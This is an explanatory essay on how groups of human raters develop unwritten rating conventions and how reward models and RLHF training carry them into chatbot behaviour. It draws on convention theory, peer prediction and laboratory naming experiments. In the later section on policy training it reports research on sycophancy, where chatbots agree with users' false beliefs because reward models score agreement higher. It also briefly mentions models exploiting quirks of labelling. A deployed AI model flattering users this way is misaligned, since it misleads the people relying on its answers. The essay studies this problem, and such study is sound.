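# How groups of raters develop shared conventions and how reward models learn them

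## What raters do and how their choices train a reward model

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgement. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict text, but that skill alone does not make it answer questions well. So the company pays people to compare the model's answers and record which ones they prefer, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare answers are called raters ("annotators" or "labelers" in much of the literature), and those who work on one project under the same managers and checks form a rater pool. They follow written guidelines that explain what makes an answer good.

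Rating guidelines use ordinary words such as "helpful" and "complete". People who apply these words all day, discuss hard cases and are marked on their consistency may develop an in-group convention, a shared way of applying the words that nobody wrote down and an outsider would not guess. Such a convention can reach the public only through four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: raters develop it, their recorded choices reflect it, a reward model learns it from those choices, and further training carries it into the chatbot's answers.

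### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained with the help of about 40 contractors. One of its sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose the model writes two answers. Answer A gives five ideas, one line each. Answer B gives the same five, with a paragraph explaining each and a closing summary. A rater reads both and picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

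OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time because one ranking yields many pairs, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. Other projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale with five or eight steps. Even then, developers often reduce the reply to a plain choice before training. The resulting pair doesn't include the rater's reasons, so it doesn't show whether the closing summary decided the choice.

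The pairs go into training a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers, it reads:

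P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the reward model gives answer B a score of 1.5 and answer A a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, in effect a prediction that a rater will pick B 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a difference of 2.2 would give 0.90. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

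Training compares the model's prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty, or loss, for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that choice. Our rater picked B, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the rater picked A, the loss would have been −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the model more. Repeating these corrections over a large set of pairs (OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts) produces a model that can score answers no rater has seen. The model estimates which answer these raters would choose, and the loss formula has no term for whether they chose well.

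In the last stage, the chatbot, which engineers call the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answers become more likely. No rater takes part in this step. To keep the policy from producing strange text that scores well, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's wording moves away from the starting model's. Raters can then compare answers from the improved policy to start the cycle again.

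Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the chatbot directly on the pairs. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a project to build Polish language models, lists this as an option for its own data. Many developers also let another AI model do some of the judging. Developers have not disclosed how much of the preference data behind the latest chatbots comes from people and how much from AI. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

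### The guidelines and the checks

OpenAI told raters in its final evaluations that a helpful output should follow the user's intention and help the user solve the task. Its examples included writing in clear language and "not giving overly long or rambling answers". This gives limited help to a rater comparing the two career answers, who must still decide whether five paragraphs and a summary are rambling or five bare lines are too thin. OpenAI suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and ended the instructions by telling them to use their best judgement.

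Because judgements differ, projects check their raters. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed the advice on this and then examined 591 papers that introduce text datasets. The same handful of methods turns up in projects that collect preferences:

- A qualification test gives applicants a small set of tasks and compares their answers with known ones or has experts judge them. OpenAI's test measured, among other things, how far candidates ranked answers as its own researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement.
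- In calibration, raters label practice items, see where they differ from the reference labels and talk it over. *PLLuM* describes 100 such items, followed by group debriefings meant to "align interpretations of task guidelines".
- Gold items are test items with answers fixed in advance, mixed into the real work. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, made them 5% of its pairs and threw out the data of any rater who failed.
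- Adjudication settles disputes over a label, most often by majority vote. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, pairs of raters who disagreed had to discuss the case, and stubborn disputes went up the ranks as far as the algorithm developers.
- A quality audit is a review of finished labels by someone more senior, who can send work back. *Cheems* had one team check 30% of the labels and a second team check another 30%.

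Refining the instructions given to raters raises their agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, the share of items on which all three annotators gave the same verdict on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75 after the team refined its instructions over several pilot rounds. It is less certain that higher agreement improves the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not make the model more accurate.

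Nearly all of these checks compare raters' choices with a judgment from inside the project, such as a researcher's ranking, an expert's gold answer, or a colleague's vote. None of the methods listed requires a comparison with the judgments of chatbot users.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters, since people who guess will also agree some of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the training data, but a rater choosing at random would have reached 50%. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

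κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each decide whether 100 answers are "complete".

| | Ben: complete | Ben: not complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: complete | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ana: not complete | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Ana calls 50% of the answers complete and Ben calls 60% complete. If they kept to those proportions but judged without reading, both would say "complete" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and both would say "not complete" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. With chance agreement also at 0.50, the 72% agreement on summaries gives a κ of about 0.44.

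Kappa depends on how common each label is. If Ana and Ben each called 90 of the 100 answers complete, chance alone would make them agree on 82, so an actual agreement rate of 82% would give a kappa of zero. The correction for chance can also be too harsh. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the "#Keep4o" backlash among chatbot users, two coders marked 1,482 posts for the presence or absence of ten themes. They agreed 94.9% of the time, yet kappa averaged only about 0.51 because some themes were very rare. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels and came out at 0.93. Measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea as kappa to larger groups of raters.

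These numbers all measure reliability, the extent to which raters agree. Validity is whether the judgements capture what the project set out to measure. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and point out that nobody can measure validity directly.

Suppose that after a calibration session Ana and Ben both start to call an answer complete only if it ends with a summary. They now rarely disagree, and kappa rises towards 1. Users of the chatbot might still reject dozens of the hundred labels, because to them "complete" means that nothing they need is missing. Their objections would not change kappa, which is calculated only from Ana's and Ben's labels. Measuring the difference requires a second group of people to judge the same items. Agreement between the two groups is a separate quantity called cross-replication reliability.

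Developers have acknowledged the problem for years. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their raters did not write the prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted. They said their training aligned the model with a specific group, mostly the raters and the researchers themselves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment with hired raters, calls it "perilous" to test a model with the same workforce that trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgements, but not that those judgements "capture what we really care about". Using the same workforce for both also gives the model an incentive to exploit oddities of the labelling process.

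### What counts as an in-group convention

A way of using a criterion is a convention only if the members of a pool share it, they acquired it by working in the pool, and competent outsiders with the same written guidelines judge differently. The rule about closing summaries, for example, is a convention only if most raters in the pool apply it, new recruits ignore it in their first week but follow it a month later, and fluent readers from elsewhere, using the same guidelines, pass answers that the pool fails for lacking a summary.

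The standard checks are fairly good at catching a single rater's quirk. A rater who marks down every bulleted list will disagree with colleagues, and those disagreements lower kappa, a measure of agreement between raters.

Biases that most people share, such as a preference for longer answers, are harder to tell apart from conventions, because they too leave agreement between raters high. In *Cheems*, both the 29 professional annotators and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that served as a second judge, tended to favour the longer of two answers when the difference in length was moderate. When the difference was very large, the humans tended to prefer the shorter one, and the researchers considered the preferences weak overall. Raters probably bring this preference for length to the job, and outsiders would show it too. A reward model can still learn it, and Lambert lists wordiness among the biases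 that pass from the data into finished models. But hiring different raters would not remove it, and a chatbot's wordiness is not by itself evidence of a convention. A pool of raters could strengthen a preference that most people share, but only the excess over what outsiders prefer would then count as a convention.

Technical definitions fail for a different reason, which is that they are in the text. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 pairs of English sentences, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one of their examples, the first sentence is about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the second is about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. Most people would see no conflict, since boats can sink in both oceans. The sentences contradict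 each other only if we assume they describe the same event. Giving each pair one correct label requires deciding whether to make that assumption, and either decision causes problems. Without the assumption, almost no two everyday sentences contradict each other, but with it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch.

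Bowman and colleagues dealt with this in their instructions. They showed workers the caption of a photo and asked for another caption that was "definitely" false of the same photo. Two captions of one photo describe the same scene, so under these instructions the boat sentences contradict each other. The label departs from ordinary usage, but anyone who reads the instructions can work it out, so it isn't an in-group convention.

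Bowman and colleagues conceded that the photo set-up reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker still had to infer that the dog in the new caption was the same dog. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), a follow-up project, extended the task to many kinds of text. Its researchers doubted that anyone could write explicit rules on this point that untrained annotators would easily understand. They ran pilots, talked with their annotators and revised the prompts, and were surprised to find agreement nearly as high as in the original dataset. They concluded that the annotators had agreed on a single definition of the task. Their agreement doesn't establish how much of that definition came from the final prompts and how much from the discussions. To find out, someone would have to give the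 prompts to people who had missed the discussions and compare the labels.

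## Theory: why checking for agreement produces conventions and why reward models keep them

Groups often settle on a rule that nobody proposed. The philosopher David Lewis explained how this can happen in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the standard one in philosophy. Lewis's account helps explain why a pool of raters might adopt a private meaning of "complete" and keep it. Whether a reward model learns that meaning depends instead on the mathematics of averaging and training.

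### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people mostly want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would work. In one of his examples, the telephone system in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off every local call after three minutes. To resume the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because they blocked each other if both rang. Residents soon adopted the habit of having the original caller ring back. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, but once most people had adopted this one, anyone who departed from it failed to get through.

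Lewis first roughly defined a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. His later version adds that a different regularity would also have worked, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Game theorists call such a state an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing alone.

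An equilibrium can be bad for the people in it. Lewis borrows Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they catch a stag together and badly if each catches rabbits. The stag escapes if even one hunter leaves, so when everyone else is chasing rabbits, nobody gains by going after the stag. Lewis counts the rabbit hunting as a convention too. A convention can also continue after the people who started it leave. In another example, four campers agree to look for firewood in four different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them, yet each still searches in his own direction because that is how to find wood. A rater pool with high turnover could keep a rule about "complete" in the same way.

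The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes philosophers' objections to nearly every part of the definition. Tyler Burge's objection is the most relevant to raters. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still a convention, even though they know of no alternative. Raters could likewise be convinced that "complete" just means what their pool takes it to mean.

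### A matching game for two raters

In an invented project, two raters separately mark each answer "complete" or "not complete" and earn a bonus whenever they match. A rater can use the ordinary meaning of "complete" and judge whether the answer leaves out anything the user needs. Or the rater can check whether the answer ends with a caveat, such as advice to consult a professional, and mark it complete if it does. In this example, half of all answers are complete, half end with a caveat, and the two are independent.

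Suppose two raters read answers for meaning, which is hard, and each gets it right 82% of the time. They agree on about 70% of answers, including those they both get wrong. If they look for a caveat instead, which is easy, and each gets it right 97.5% of the time, they agree on 95%. If one reads for meaning and the other looks for caveats, they agree only by chance, on 50%.

| Share of answers on which the raters match | Colleague reads for meaning | Colleague looks for a caveat |
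|---|---|---|
| Rater reads for meaning | 70% | 50% |
| Rater looks for a caveat | 50% | 95% |

Both methods are equilibria. If a rater's colleague reads for meaning, switching to looking for caveats would lower their agreement from 70% to 50%. If the colleague looks for caveats, going back to reading for meaning would lower it from 95% to 50%. The bonus therefore gives raters a reason to keep whichever method is already in use.

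In practice a rater doesn't know for certain what a colleague does. Lewis pointed out that people need only be sufficiently confident in what others will do, and that how confident depends on the payoffs. Let q be the probability that the colleague looks for caveats. The rater's chances of a match are then:

Looking for a caveat: 0.95q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.45q

Reading for meaning: 0.50q + 0.70(1 − q) = 0.70 − 0.20q

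The two are equal when q = 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. Above that, a rater earns more by relying on the caveat instead of reading, and each rater who switches strengthens the reason for the rest to do the same. Below it, raters have a reason to drift back to reading. In a pool of 40 raters paired at random, switching earns more once at least 13 of a rater's 39 colleagues use the caveat.

Thirteen people could develop a shared convention without any bad intent. Lewis thought that people who can't communicate tend to pick the option that stands out, and that precedent is one thing that makes an option stand out. A calibration session makes an option stand out and sets a precedent for it. If a team lead explains a label by pointing to the caveat at the end of the answer, everyone in the room hears it and knows that the others have too. The raters don't have to reason about one another, either.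 In one family of learning models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people choose the best reply to what others have done so far. A rater who notices which labels get corrected and adjusts is doing roughly that.

The project's quality figures would improve throughout as raters switched from reading the responses to judging by caveats. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, but the share of labels that are right in the ordinary sense would fall from 82% to 50%, no better than chance.

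A cue unrelated to completeness is an extreme case, and someone would probably notice it. Raters are more likely to adopt a cue that is partly right. Suppose caveats appear in two-thirds of complete answers and one-third of incomplete ones. A caveat-spotter and a reader would then match on about 60% of answers instead of 50%, and the switching point would fall from 31% to about 22%. The pool would end up with labels that are right about 66% of the time, well below the 82% that reading gives. The effort of careful reading also lowers the switching point. In the original game, it falls to 23% if avoiding that effort matters as much to a rater as avoiding a five-point drop in matches.

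This game simplifies real rating work. Most preference projects don't pay a bonus for each match, so the bonus stands in for looser pressures such as audits, agreement scores and the risk of removal. Real raters have more than two methods to choose from, and many want to do the job well regardless of pay. This motivation has the opposite effect to effort, so it raises the switching point. The game shows that checks for agreement can hold a convention in place once enough raters use it. Experiments and field studies are needed to measure how often this happens in real rater pools.

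### Gold items written by insiders

Gold items can reinforce the convention even though their answers are fixed in advance and colleagues can't change them. If the people who write those answers already use the caveat, checking a rater against a gold item has the same effect as checking them against a colleague who always uses it.

Let g be the weight of gold items in a rater's overall score. The switching point among colleagues becomes:

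q = (0.31 − g) / (1 − g)

With a weight of 20%, a rater gains by switching to the caveat once 13% of colleagues use it. With a weight above 31%, the caveat is the better choice even if no colleague uses it, so reading for meaning is no longer an equilibrium. The weight can be much larger than the share of items, as in *Reward Lightning*, where a rater who failed a small set of gold items lost everything.

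Gold answers from people who read for meaning have the opposite effect, though a weaker one. If these answers match other careful readers 70% of the time and raters who look for caveats 50% of the time, they need a weight above 69% to break a caveat convention that the whole pool follows. Below that weight, a rater still earns more by following the convention, despite the losses on gold items.

### What peer prediction offers

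Economists and computer scientists have looked for better ways to pay people for judgements that nobody can check against the truth. The field is called peer prediction, after the method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004).

They first showed the problem with paying raters only for agreement. Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A rater who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good experience. If she is paid only for matching the next rater's report, she can expect to earn more by lying and reporting a good experience.

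Their remedy is to use her report to forecast the next rater's report, then pay her according to how accurate the forecast is. Under one common scoring formula, honestly reporting the bad experience earns her −0.69 on average, while falsely reporting a good one earns −0.75. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing which report earns more. Honesty is the better choice for her provided that she expects the next rater to be honest too and that the system knows the relevant probabilities.

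Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers score highly when they are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of raters call a response incomplete when the group predicted 20%, "incomplete" scores well even though it is the minority view, so a rater who thinks she is in the minority has no reason to hide her view.

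These methods reward raters for reporting what they really think, so they would help a rater who privately reads "complete" in the ordinary way but has been going along with her colleagues. They do much less about a convention that raters believe in. A rater who has come to see the caveat as part of what "complete" means is being honest when she fails an answer for lacking one. And because the predictions come from the same pool, raters who share the convention will also predict it.

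There is another difficulty, which the field recognised early. In Miller and colleagues' method some equilibria pay more than telling the truth does, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes in its history of the subject. The worry is usually about uninformative equilibria, in which raters ignore what they have seen and, for instance, call everything complete. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published an influential fix in 2013 for tasks with two possible labels. Raters earn their rate of agreement on items they share, minus the agreement one would expect from their labels on separate items:

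payment = agreement on the same item − agreement expected across different items

If everyone always says "complete", both terms equal 1 and the payment is zero. Careful reading in our game earns 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the idea to tasks with more than two labels. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studied raters whose impressions vary continuously but who must report yes or no. In its main model, where impressions are normally distributed, the uninformative equilibria under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule are unstable, so a pool that strays slightly from one tends to move further away.

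Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the incentive to label by the caveat, because raters who do so vary their labels from item to item and vary them together. When paired with each other, they earn 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.20 that paired careful readers earn. A reader paired with a caveat-spotter earns nothing on average. If q is the share of raters who use the caveat, the switching point is where 0.45q equals 0.20(1 − q), which is still 31%. It stays the same because the subtraction lowers every payment by the same amount.

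Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved a more general result about payment rules that use only graders' reports and no prior knowledge of how the graders' observations relate to one another. For every such rule, there are settings in which some other equilibrium pays everyone more than honest, careful grading does. In their running example, students grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, but these may reveal nothing about its quality. Honest, careful grading isn't guaranteed to pay best because the rule can't distinguish a grade based on the argument from one based on the formatting.

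Gao and colleagues recommended a simpler scheme. Trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, check a random share of the items. Graders earn more for agreeing with the evaluators on those items and a flat rate on the rest. In our game this removes the incentive to rely on the caveat, because graders no longer earn anything for matching colleagues. On the checked items, reading matches the evaluators 70% of the time and caveat-spotting 50%, however many colleagues use the caveat. The project only has to check enough items to make reading worth the extra effort. Gao and colleagues also proved that their scheme needs fewer trusted checks than combining such checks with any of the applicable peer-prediction methods they knew of.

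Evaluators can make mistakes, but the guarantee holds only if those mistakes are not biased in one direction. Evaluators promoted from a pool of raters who use the caveat would be biased toward it, and the scheme would then pay raters directly for following the convention.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared shift

Suppose some raters in a pool have adopted the caveat and their choices go into the training data for a reward model. Collecting more data cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors that point the same way.

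In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out the mathematics for a different cause. They suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They note that the same reasoning applies to a systematic shift from any source, so it also applies to conventions.

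Take pairs of answers that are equally good except that one ends with a caveat. Careful readers would pick the caveat half the time, so the starting probability p₀ is 0.50. Let f be the share of choices that come from shifted raters, and δ the amount by which their probability of picking the caveat differs from everyone else's. The probability across the whole dataset is:

p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of the choices come from raters who favour the caveat by an extra 15 percentage points, then fδ = 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

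Random error, by contrast, shrinks as the number of choices grows. In 100 independent choices, the share favoring the caveat will typically differ from its true value by about five percentage points, enough to hide a three-point shift. In 10,000 choices, the typical error is half a point, so the same shift is clear. More data from the same pool therefore makes the convention easier for a reward model to learn.

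Raters who work under the same conditions may also make correlated errors, so that together they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those raters supply about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but leaves the average shift at fδ. The 0.1 is illustrative, since no one has directly measured this correlation among the people who rate chatbot answers.

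Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.53 probability that raters prefer the answer with the caveat means its reward is higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. A test on new labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal a problem, because a reward model that gives caveats a small bonus would predict those labels better than one that doesn't.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

A reward gap of 0.12 looks harmless, but policy training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model (the standard version uses a measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

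(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / β)

An extra reward of 0.12 thus multiplies an answer's odds by e^(0.12/β). With β = 0.1, that is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If 20% of the starting model's answers end with a caveat, the odds of a caveat are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.3 gives odds of about 0.83, so a three-point tilt in the raters' choices raises the share of the chatbot's answers with a caveat by about 25 points, to 45%.

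The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5 the share rises only to about 24%, and with β = 0.05 it reaches 73%. The calculation assumes that answers with and without caveats earn otherwise similar rewards, and that training reaches the ideal solution, though in practice training only approximates it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and say the size of any effect in real systems is unknown. Their evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from preference ranking. The audit they propose would give 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available model, taken from successive stages of training, and compare the emotional style of the answers. Even a positive result would not show that the raters' state was the cause. Showing that would require controlled experiments or records of individual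 raters, which developers keep private.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when policy training amplifies a bias. They study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their main results hold for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Light training makes the feature more common if, among the starting model's answers, those with the feature earn a higher average reward than those without it.

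That gap in reward depends only on how raters choose between an answer with the feature and one without. A feature can win most of these comparisons and still lower the average reward, because the reward model works with log-odds, which give lopsided results great weight. Suppose the caveat wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such comparisons, but in the remaining tenth it spoils the answer and wins only 1% of the time. It still wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so light training would make caveats rarer. A convention that occasionally produces terrible answers may therefore disappear in training even though raters usually favour it. The effect of heavy training is harder to predict, because a few answers with very high rewards can reverse it.

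The effect of a convention also depends on the starting model, because this kind of training changes how often the chatbot produces things it already produces. A convention about something the model almost never writes therefore has little effect. With the same reward gap and β = 0.1, a caveat that appears in 1% of the starting model's answers would appear in only about 3% after training.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. As the number of answers to choose from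 increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on those where it scored correction higher.

The experiment supports the last step of the chain, in which a tilt in the reward model changes what the chatbot writes. Shapira and colleagues didn't trace the tilt in those public reward models to particular raters, and a liking for agreement may be common to most people, not just one pool of raters.

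## Laboratory experiments on how groups form private codes

Lewis's theory and the matching game explain why a shared rule would last once enough raters used it. Laboratory experiments show how easily people create such rules. Most of these experiments use pictures with no standard name, so any name the participants come to share must have come from the group. Groups usually develop shared names in less than an hour.

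### Pairs who talk

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of Stanford students with a screen between them. Both students had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram figure, an abstract silhouette made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put their own cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time.

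Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth trial, the description was just "the ice skater". Pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as a process of offering and accepting descriptions. The director offers one, and the matcher either accepts it, often with a plain "okay", or asks for more until both are satisfied. They can then reuse the agreed description. The share of placements that needed only one description and one acceptance rose from 18% in the first trial to 84% in the sixth.

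Directors' descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from one card to the next in the first trial, but by only 0.4 in the sixth and last. By then, directors had a settled name for each figure and used it wherever the card came up in the order. A simpler explanation for the shortening is that fewer cards remained to be confused with one another, but that should have shortened descriptions by about as much in the last trial as in the first.

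Raters who discuss hard cases in a calibration session are in a similar position. Suppose a team spends ten minutes on an answer that lists five options and recommends none, and someone calls it "a menu". A month later the raters may be marking answers down as "menus", though the word isn't in the guidelines.

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, added overhearers to the tangram task, who heard everything the director and matcher said and tried to arrange the figures themselves but couldn't speak. They did worse than the matchers, a result that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite as support for the collaborative theory. A director stops explaining once the matcher has understood, and an overhearer who is still puzzled can't say so. Similarly, an auditor who reads the full transcript of a calibration session, or a new recruit who reads back through the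 team's chat, might not learn what the group's terms mean.

### What happens when a newcomer arrives

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) used a similar task to study why company mergers fail. Their "firms" were pairs of students with identical sets of 16 office pictures. In each round a "manager" described eight of the pictures in a set order, and an "employee" had to pick them out. They swapped roles every round and earned more the faster they finished.

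The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth. One pair first described a picture in detail, including the men's ties and the woman's short, blond hair, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like their professor.

Weber and Camerer then merged the firms. A manager described the pictures to two employees at once, one from the manager's own firm and one from the other. The average time rose to 130 seconds, with increases in all 11 sessions. The newcomers took 146 seconds and the old employees 114, so even people who knew the code slowed down while the manager explained it to someone else. In the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, times averaged 61 seconds, still above the 52 seconds the separate firms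 had reached. In five control sessions, groups that had three members from the start learned as quickly as pairs, so the extra listener doesn't explain the slowdown.

Participants underestimated how much trouble the merger would cause. Before it took place, they guessed the average time for the next ten rounds. They could see both firms' full records and could win up to $10 for accuracy. The average guess was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 guesses were too low.

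They also tended to blame one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, the newcomers gave their old manager 6.7 and the new one 4.8. The old employees gave their manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. Managers also rated newcomers lower, but that difference could be due to chance. In one session, a manager kept telling a newcomer to look for the coffee mugs. The newcomer, who knew the picture by the cupboard at the back, asked whether it had a cupboard. The manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

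This is probably the most useful experiment for understanding rater pools, because it suggests that people fluent in a code underestimate how strange it is. A new rater who reads "complete" in the ordinary way will look careless to a senior colleague, and low agreement scores will seem to confirm that impression. If the project then removes its lowest scorers, it loses the people whose disagreement could have exposed the convention. Weber and Camerer suspected that managers with the power to fire newcomers would do so too hastily, but they didn't test this.

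### Groups of strangers

Rater pools are larger than two or three people, and many raters never speak to most of their colleagues. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a whole group can reach a convention without conversation or a leader. Volunteers recruited online worked in pairs, with both partners typing a name for the same photograph of a face at the same time. Both earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. Participants didn't know how many people were playing and earned nothing for agreement across the group.

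In some groups, anyone could be paired with anyone. In others, each person had only four possible partners, either their nearest neighbours in a chain or people picked at random from the group.

In fully mixed groups of 24, one name spread to more than 60% of players by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and a single group of 96 also converged. Groups with fixed partners matched faster at first, and in some of them half of all attempts matched by round 4. But they then split into subgroups, each with its own name, and the most popular name never reached more than 45% of players.

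A simple rule reproduces these results. Each player remembers the names that have come up so far and picks one of them. When a name produces a match, the player forgets all the others. Participants' choices were consistent with this rule 95% of the time. They didn't need to know what the whole group was doing, and in a survey afterwards, players in the mixed groups all knew the winning name but not how many people were using it. The main comparison covers only 13 groups, but the difference was large. The top name reached an average of 96% in mixed groups and about a third or less in the others.

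For a rater pool, the pattern of contact affects whether the usual checks would notice a convention. Take the 40 raters of the matching game and split them into four closed teams of ten. Suppose each team adopts its own easy cue for "complete", unrelated to the cues of the other teams. Teammates agree on 95% of answers and raters from different teams on 50%. Two raters drawn at random are teammates 23% of the time, so agreement across the pool is:

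0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60

With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is about 0.21, low enough that someone would investigate. If the project instead mixed all 40 raters and they settled on one cue, kappa would be 0.90. Rotating raters between teams is a sensible way to even out their standards, but it could replace several conventions that are visible in the agreement figures with one that isn't.

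### Larger groups and the case against private codes

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that small groups developed codes that differed from one group to the next, and that large groups differed much less. This suggests that codes are not purely a matter of accident.

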